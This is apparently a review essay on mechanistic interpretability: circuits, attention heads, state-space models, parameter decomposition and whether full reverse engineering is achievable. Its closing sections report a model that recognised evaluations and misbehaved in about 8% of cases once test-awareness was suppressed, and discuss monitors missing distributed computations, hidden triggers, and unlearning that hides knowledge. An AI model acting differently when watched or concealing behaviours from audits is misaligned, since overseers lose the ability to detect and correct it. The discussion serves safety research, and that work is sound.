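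In the rank-one network described earlier, almost any of the 1,000 neurons reveals the stored bit, so the sum over neurons is close to 1,000 bits and Ψ is about −999. The bit is stored redundantly, with no synergy, even though the whole population maintains it. A population can therefore perform a computation jointly without any synergy in what its neurons represent. Claim 3, that no small set of parts carries the computation, is about which parts perform it, while synergy is about which parts hold information.

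Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the rule for redundancy. They also note that a full decomposition is infeasible for six or more sources, which is why Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined pairs. It is unclear which redundancy rule that study used, because its paper gives an older formula while Riedl and Rosas describe it as using the smaller-of-two rule above. Once these choices are stated, the criterion makes claims of emergence testable. But the system of s and n would count as emergent in one set of coordinates and not in the other, so the criterion cannot be used to determine whether heads were the right parts.

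### How many heads a circuit needs

In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys, which help determine how much attention each position gets, and its own values, which are the information the head passes on. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values to save memory.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models ranged from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were copying from a repeated random sequence, recalling facts such as the capital of France, and indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most damaging, and counted how many removals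 it took to do 80% of the possible damage.

| Task | Pythia, smallest to largest | Qwen2.5, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copying | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that each model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that all three models in a family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query circuits concentrate in one or two heads, while multi-head circuits spread over tens to hundreds. The contrast is large for most of the factual tests but does not hold for every test. The indirect-object task took at most five head removals in Pythia, and copying took six in the larger Qwen models. The smallest Pythia could not do the copying task, and the paper's text gives eight removals, not one, for facts in the smallest Qwen.

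The counts are also not quite comparable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts seven heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive unit was in the first layer for both indirect objects and facts. A first-layer unit needed for two such different abilities may prepare the input for much of the network, which would make it a bottleneck rather than the circuit for either task. The two families also differ in training data and tokenizers, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

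### Different circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked whether a model has only one working circuit for a task. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and about 32,500 edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They searched for a sparse set of edges that could do a task with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges.

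On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name higher on every test sentence, but they had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two circuits. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. On other standard tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Older search methods were also unstable, and one gave different circuits when only the names in the sentences changed.

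A theorem in the paper explains why alternatives should exist. If the edges' contributions to an answer are roughly additive, some sets of edges with little in common must have nearly the same total, because there are so many possible sets. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the score for "Mary" relative to "John". The first and fourth add 5, and so do the second and third, although the pairs share no edge. Small differences in the total do not matter as long as the right name still scores higher.

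But the two circuits are not independent copies. When Chen and colleagues removed the first one, the rest of the network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but it chose correctly only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

Repeated searches suggest that different circuits for the same task share a core. Across 20 circuits for identifying indirect objects, 7,382 edges appeared at least once and only 11 appeared in all 20, yet those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three of the 11 form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, and those three alone were 86.7% accurate.

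Chen and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea of an essential core. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they separated the sentences by the order of the names, they also found working circuits without any of the three edges, but they could not find an accurate one for both orders together. These results suggest that no single edge is indispensable but that accuracy depends heavily on a few edges.

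Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although Niu worked on both studies. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. Each model was given five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The sequences covered four ranges of word frequency, and a control condition mixed the ranges.

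The differences between circuits seemed to reflect little specialisation by frequency range. In the largest model, two circuits from the same range shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and two from different ranges shared 36.6%. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one range helped 81–97% as much on the other ranges, depending on the model. Most of these edges also did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same range. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

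A causal test supported the same conclusion. The researchers replaced a model's activity on one sequence with its activity on a sequence from another frequency range, and in the four larger models the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. The method can also detect real differences. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

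The heads were more stable than the edges. Copying relies on previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding word, and on induction heads, which use that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern belonged to the core that every condition shared.

The studies may be partly compatible, because Chen and colleagues measured overlap in edges. Two circuits with over a thousand edges each could share few edges and still connect many of the same 144 heads. Their search also rewarded differences between circuits, and they compared the circuits' structure and accuracy rather than their intermediate results. Low overlap in edges therefore does not show that GPT-2 identifies indirect objects in two different ways.

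One circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with no circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on questions about which object was in which box, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. When they searched for a circuit using a mixture of the two tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and those scores would not have revealed the mixture.

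They then made variants of four single tasks by changing features such as word order or the number of people, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other. Still, some tasks that look uniform to a researcher seem to involve more than one mechanism. Counting circuits is therefore a poor way to count mechanisms, and swapping activity between conditions is a better test.

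### What training leaves undecided

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, proved that a training objective can determine what the heads do together without determining what each contributes. Their model has one layer, three heads and three input features. It outputs a weighted sum of the features, and the weight on feature j is itself a sum over heads:

wⱼ = c₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼ + c₃ⱼ,

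where c₁ⱼ is the first head's share, and so on. The training error depends only on the total weights. If the best weight for a feature is 1, the heads can contribute 1, 0 and 0, or a third each, or 5, −4 and 0, and the error is the same.

Gradient descent from small random starting values nevertheless puts nearly all of each feature into a single head. While a head's parameters are small, its share of a feature is approximately the product of four of them, so each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. If all four have the same value θ, this becomes

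dθ/dt = rθ³,

where r is the error that remains in the feature's total weight, up to a constant, and is the same for every head. Let θ start at 0.011 in one head and 0.010 in another. By the time the first has grown to 1, the second has reached only 0.024, and its share is 0.024⁴, less than a millionth. The total weight is then about right, so r approaches zero and growth stops.

Each head is equally likely to specialise in a given feature. Training produces a sharp division, but another run from different starting values could produce an equally sharp one with the heads' roles exchanged. Finding a specialised head in one trained model is therefore no reason to expect the same head to have that role in another.

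The proof also shows how removing a head can improve a well-trained model's performance on a task. Suppose two tasks use the same feature, whose correct weight is 0 in task A and 2 in task B. The model must use one weight for both tasks, so the best compromise is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. With probability 4/9, the head that carries this feature carries neither of the other two features. Removing that head lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

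Nguyen and colleagues also found that removing heads improved real language models. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each on four benchmarks, using separate examples to choose up to three heads to remove. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. They do not claim that the mechanism in their small model explains these gains. Even so, the gains are a reason to interpret ablation results cautiously, since a head that looks harmful on one benchmark may be useful on another.

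The theorem assumes that the features arrive on separate axes, that the heads cannot mix them, and that any one head can handle a feature alone. The last assumption is false for Haiku's boundary heads, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their work to collapse into one head.

### Evidence from state-space models

Mamba, a family of state-space models, keeps a state of fixed size as it reads the text, and a gate sets how strongly each token overwrites that state. In Mamba-1, every channel (one coordinate of the layer's activity) has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, and the channels in a head share one gate.

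Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied heads whose gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, two selection methods each picked 254 such heads, and only 13 heads were in both sets. They silenced each set and measured how much more this raised the prediction error than silencing random sets of the same size did. The error is in nats, and a rise of 1 nat means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

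| Heads silenced | Extra error just after the start of a text | Extra error where the next token is a line break |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that one selection method finds a circuit, but not the only one. Just after the start of a text, though, the second set's effect seems to come from the 13 heads that the two sets share. The experiment also does not establish that the sets are alternatives. They may be two halves of one mechanism, both of which the model needs, whereas each of the circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 could do the task alone.

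The gates were a poor guide to what the heads do. Disturbing the gates of the first set changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats across two model sizes. In Mamba-1, disturbing the gates raised the error after the start of a text by 1.7 to 3.0 nats, although the disturbance was stronger there. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a gate across channels spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads. Venkatesh found that shared keys and values were associated with more concentrated circuits, which is the opposite pattern. Neither study changed the sharing alone, so both explanations are still hypotheses.

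The evidence for separate roles is better for retrieval, the ability to find and use something from earlier in a text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found the same two-step mechanism in both transformers and state-space models. If a list contains the entry "scallops:50", a gather head condenses the entry into the line break that follows it. An aggregate head then picks out the line break that matches the question and extracts the answer.

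In a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing one gather head or one aggregate head reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on tasks that mostly test knowledge stayed at 39%. State-space models also depend on a few such heads among thousands, but they need more of them than transformers because their attention-like patterns are too smooth to shift sharply between tokens.

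Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used this division of labour to build new models. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one harmed performance on a simple lookup task. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the others with state-space heads and trained the hybrid to imitate the original. On retrieval-heavy tasks, the hybrid reached 49% of the original's average score with no attention heads, 88% with five and 95% with ten. On knowledge tasks, it matched the original even with none. Ten attention heads can therefore handle most of the retrieval, but training also changed the rest of the network, so the original model may have spread the work more widely.

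## What this means for complete reverse engineering

Breaking lines, copying words and looking up entries in a list are a small fraction of what a language model does. Complete reverse engineering would give an account of everything a network computes, on rare inputs as well as ordinary ones, in terms that a person can follow and check. Each step has to make sense to somebody, but nobody has to hold the whole account in mind, just as no single engineer does for a whole operating system. Checking the account also has to take less work than running the network on every input, which is the standard used for compact proofs about small networks.

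Complete reverse engineering remains a viable goal if no neuron has a single job (claim 1) or if the parts appear only after a linear change of coordinates (claim 2), but the account has to list directions instead of neurons. If some computations have a short description but no small set of parts (claim 3), researchers also have to find the equation that describes the population. Only claim 4, that no description much shorter than the network exists, would make the goal unattainable.

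Claim 4 is probably true of some of the information stored in language models. No rule gives the capital of a country from its name, so an account of a model's information about capitals needs an entry for every country. Such a table is long, but people can follow and check it one entry at a time. Complete reverse engineering would be hopeless for a network whose entries interfere with each other so much that nobody can check one without the rest.

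### Why activity alone may not be enough

A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to extract features from a layer's activity without using the weights that later act on that activity. Some critics think such methods will fail, because the activity does not determine how the network uses it.

The squaring layer from the first section makes the problem easy to see. It multiplies all its neurons' outputs by 2/1000 before adding them up. Now take a second layer with the same neurons, but multiply the output of the neuron with threshold t by 6t/1000 instead. The sum is then very nearly

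6 ∫₀ˣ t(x − t) dt = x³.

The neurons in both layers have identical activity on every input, even though one layer squares x and the other cubes it. A dictionary trained on that activity would therefore be the same for both. It would probably contain several features for overlapping ranges of x, like the features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and you couldn't tell from them which function the layer computes.

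A dictionary can also learn patterns in the data that the network never uses. Or it can divide real features differently from the network, for example, by learning nine coloured shapes instead of three colours and three shapes.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides the activity differently from the model. Somebody who knows that a model represents red squares and red circles can add up their effects to get the effect of red, and is much better off than somebody who has only the raw activity. Researchers can also consider each feature's effect on the output. The critics answer that the neurons' own activity already contains everything, with no error, so the whole job of a decomposition is to find the combinations that matter to later computation. The critics seem to be right about complete reverse engineering, but the defenders' reply is probably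 good enough for the smaller aim of learning which concepts a model has.

Transcoders partly answer the objection, because they imitate an MLP's output and so would treat the squaring and cubing layers differently. But they imitate it using simple functions of their own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that do the computing, or to predict what editing those weights would do.

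### Looking for parts in the weights

One alternative is to divide the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length. Each of these is a candidate part, and because it has an entry for every weight, it can extend over many neurons, attention heads and layers. For example, a model's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons scattered over several layers but correspond to a single vector. Removing that vector should change the output when the model uses the fact and not otherwise.

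APD splits a model's weights into parts that have to meet three criteria. The parts should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed for any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). APD measures simplicity roughly by the rank of each part's matrices, meaning the number of independent directions they use.

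The triangle of three features in two neurons shows why all three criteria matter. Let W be the matrix with columns w₁, w₂ and w₃, and let the network output ReLU(WᵀWx), where x gives the feature strengths. Suppose one feature is active at a time.

| How to divide W | Parts needed for feature 1, 2 or 3 | Rank of each part |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it whole | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| One part per neuron (row) | 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
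| One part per feature (column) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The parts add up to W in all three cases, but only the division by feature keeps every part at rank 1 and needs just one part for each input.

APD searches for such a division by training. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output, keeps only the parts with the largest effects, and adjusts them until they reproduce the original output alone. Braun and colleagues tested it on three kinds of toy network whose correct parts they knew. It recovered the individual features of networks with superposition. In a network that computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, it found a part for each function, and it did the same in a version where the functions extended over several layers.

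Each part in APD is as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts take a thousand times the memory. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, described a cheaper successor. Its basic parts are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, each the product of two vectors, like the connections mᵢnⱼ/N in the rank-one network. Researchers can then group the pieces into larger parts. (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) mentions a related method that reconstructs the gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.)

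The 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), was the first of this series to divide a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network predicts how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. VPD multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. VPD picks some of these multipliers at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

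VPD tries removing many combinations of pieces because their effects can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tested removing all the supposedly unused pieces together could classify both as unused. Removing just one shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

The search ended with about 10,000 pieces in use, 205 of them active at a typical token. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the active pieces, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, so the probability it gave the right token fell by about a fifth on average. The original model had reached the same error after 12% of its training. Much of what a model learns late in training presumably concerns rarer patterns, so what the pieces fail to capture may be the hardest part to explain.

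Smith's objection that a catalogue can grow without adding understanding is weaker against the decomposition than against dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one above), while transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

VPD also provides evidence on whether attention heads are the right parts to study. In the second layer, one head looked like a standard previous-token head. But the largest piece of the query weights and the largest piece of the key weights together produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction from the attention scores eliminated this attention in every head that had shown much of it. A catalogue of heads would have listed one previous-token head and several weaker versions of it, even though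 a single interaction between two pieces accounts for all of them.

Listed in full, the decomposition is hardly shorter than the network. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so 10,000 pieces take between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. The 205 pieces active on a single token amount to only 1–3% of the weights, so the description is much shorter when studying one behaviour at a time.

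It is also unclear how reliable the label "unimportant" is. A 20-step search for damaging combinations made the model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.8 nats, and a 160-step search made them diverge by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps, though they say complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption and add that a network without such modularity could not be decomposed. The rank-one network is a limiting case. Its weights are already a single rank-one matrix, so a parameter decomposition should return the entire network as one part. That seems like the right unit, and it is an improvement on a thousand neurons that each look unimportant. But explaining why the bit persists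 still requires the equation for k. Changing the unit can therefore turn some apparent cases of claim 3 into single parts, but what happens inside those parts still has to be explained.

### Equations for whole populations

A second way to pursue complete reverse engineering is to accept equations of this kind as explanations and look for them in large models, but it is hard to know where to look. Researchers who studied modular addition knew from the start what the networks computed, and still needed more than a year to get from the features to the integral. Those who studied line breaks in Haiku knew that the breaks depend on a count of characters. Nobody has a list of all the quantities that a language model tracks. Methods that fit low-rank networks or latent circuits find equations automatically, but so far only for networks with a few tasks and a few latent variables.

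Two existing theories that move away from circuits might supply more general descriptions. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) names singular learning theory, which could explain how networks generalise, and computational mechanics, which could explain the geometry of a model's beliefs about its input.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggested that every small region of the data might have an explanation even if the whole has none. A researcher could wrongly conclude this about the squaring layer. Its output is a straight line between neighbouring thresholds, so the researcher could describe it correctly with a thousand linear formulas and never notice that it squares. The squaring layer does have a single unifying formula, but a network without one could only be described by its local formulas, and that description could be nearly as long as the network.

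AI agents may speed up the search. Google DeepMind's researchers already count systematic investigations by agents among the field's successes. But an agent that proposes an equation must still show that the equation holds on untested inputs. For the modular addition network, even a correct formula gave only a loose guarantee.

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

In 2025, OpenAI researchers instead changed the network itself. They trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao, who worked on them, reports that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single coordinates inside a head) are enough to explain some simple behaviours. Gao compares this with the circuit for indirect objects that researchers found in an ordinary model in 2022. That circuit contained over two dozen heads with 64 channels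 each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and left out the MLPs.

The newer circuits also passed a somewhat harder test. To show that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average. If they average over sentences from the task, the result can still carry information that all those sentences share, such as the presence of two names. OpenAI's researchers averaged over the model's general training text instead, which removes most of that information.

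A model with most of its connections missing is less capable than an ordinary model of the same size and has to be larger to match it. Gao accepts that the approach cannot itself scale to the most advanced models, and Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for that. The models are also only partly interpretable. Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits.

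A small circuit in a sparse model shows that a small circuit can produce a behaviour, but an ordinary model may produce the same behaviour with a large population of units. In that case, sparse training would have removed the distributed computation that needed explaining. Gao thinks the techniques can probably be extended to existing models, for instance by training "bridges" that tie a sparse model's activity to an ordinary model's on a narrow range of text. The nearer goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Patterns that recur there might make it easier to build an interpretable GPT-2.

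Cammarata's essay suggests that special training may be unnecessary. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Only 2–4% are not yet understood. If these estimates hold up, they remove a large obstacle, but not the problem of claim 3. Every neuron in the squaring layer also has one clear job, such as measuring how far x exceeds 0.3, yet a complete list of those jobs would not include squaring.

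### Whether to keep the goal

Gao's main argument for full understanding is that partial methods are misleading and brittle. Testing a model from the outside is like debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which confuses the programmer until a proper debugger reveals that several basic assumptions were wrong. Future systems will also differ from today's, so safety methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao thinks the field can measure its progress, since every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

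Another commenter on the essay thinks it is, because AI systems inherit more detail from the world than any person can contain. Even with plenty of time, answering just one question about the system perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If the answer can be imperfect, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. This last point seems partly right, but aiming for fewer and fewer unexplained exceptions would still lead to different research from aiming to fix this year's problems.

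Nanda, Smith and colleagues moved Google DeepMind's team to the pragmatic side because they were disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including their own. Dictionaries leave a significant error, with no sign of it going away. Models partly compensate for ablations, so causal tests give unclear results. Models now also work through long conversations and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated than those in a single pass through the network. The team wants to judge reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks, whereas Gao wants to judge it by how strict a test its explanations can pass. The team does not say that such work is useless or should stop.

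Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the goal more broadly. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules, and recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. They doubt that anyone could explain terabytes of weights in a paragraph or so. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

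The argument from size is weaker than it seems, because a trained network can be much larger than the computation it performs. Yip and colleagues' network used 512 neurons for a computation that fits in one line. Complete reverse engineering also doesn't require an explanation as short as a paragraph. The weather comparison supports claim 3 better than claim 4, since meteorologists can ignore molecules only because short equations summarise their joint behaviour so well.

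Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger argument is that much of a model's complexity handles exceptions that no simple rule covers. A compressed explanation loses these exceptions first, although they are often where the risks are. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task. A slight change in the task's format made the explanation less accurate.

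Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused mainly on full decomposition. Lindsey reports that it now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate why models have misbehaved. The team is also trying to describe models at other levels of abstraction, which leaves room for population accounts. However, Lindsey's argument for the change is based largely on urgency and does not require any of the four claims to be true.

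### What partial understanding can guarantee

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recount that researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction in the model's activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They could do this with very little idea of how the model recognised a test.

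The result shows that the misbehaviour existed, but not that 8% was its true rate, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness. A result of zero would not have shown that the model was safe. Partial understanding is generally good for establishing that something is present but poor for establishing that it is absent. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. But if the tools always miss the same tenth of the concepts, checking more often won't reveal a dangerous one among them.

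The unexplained part may also be larger on unusual inputs. The forum writer testingthewaters suggests testing claims about interpretable neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Someone hiding a behaviour would presumably choose a trigger absent from ordinary test data.

Whether a distributed computation is harder to detect depends on how the components share the information. A monitor that reads only a few neurons would work well for the rank-one network, where the bit can be read from almost any neuron. But with the two heads that carry s + n and n, examining every head in the model one at a time would reveal almost no sign of s.

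Removing a computation is a different problem, and redundancy makes it harder. In the rank-one network, resetting k to zero erases the current bit but not the ability to store one, since any small disturbance sends k back to one of its two stable values. Deleting 40% of the neurons destroys the memory, but strengthening the remaining connections by 12% would bring the overlap back above 1 and let the network store a bit again. If the network were tested right after the deletion, the removal would look completely successful even though most of the mechanism remained.

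Something similar seems to happen when developers try to make language models forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone "unlearning" of hazardous cybersecurity facts, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They showed this by comparing the neurons of the altered model with those of the original, without a complete account of either model. They also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. In both cases the researchers had an unaltered model to compare with, which greatly narrows the search. No such reference exists for a behaviour that a model acquired during its original training.
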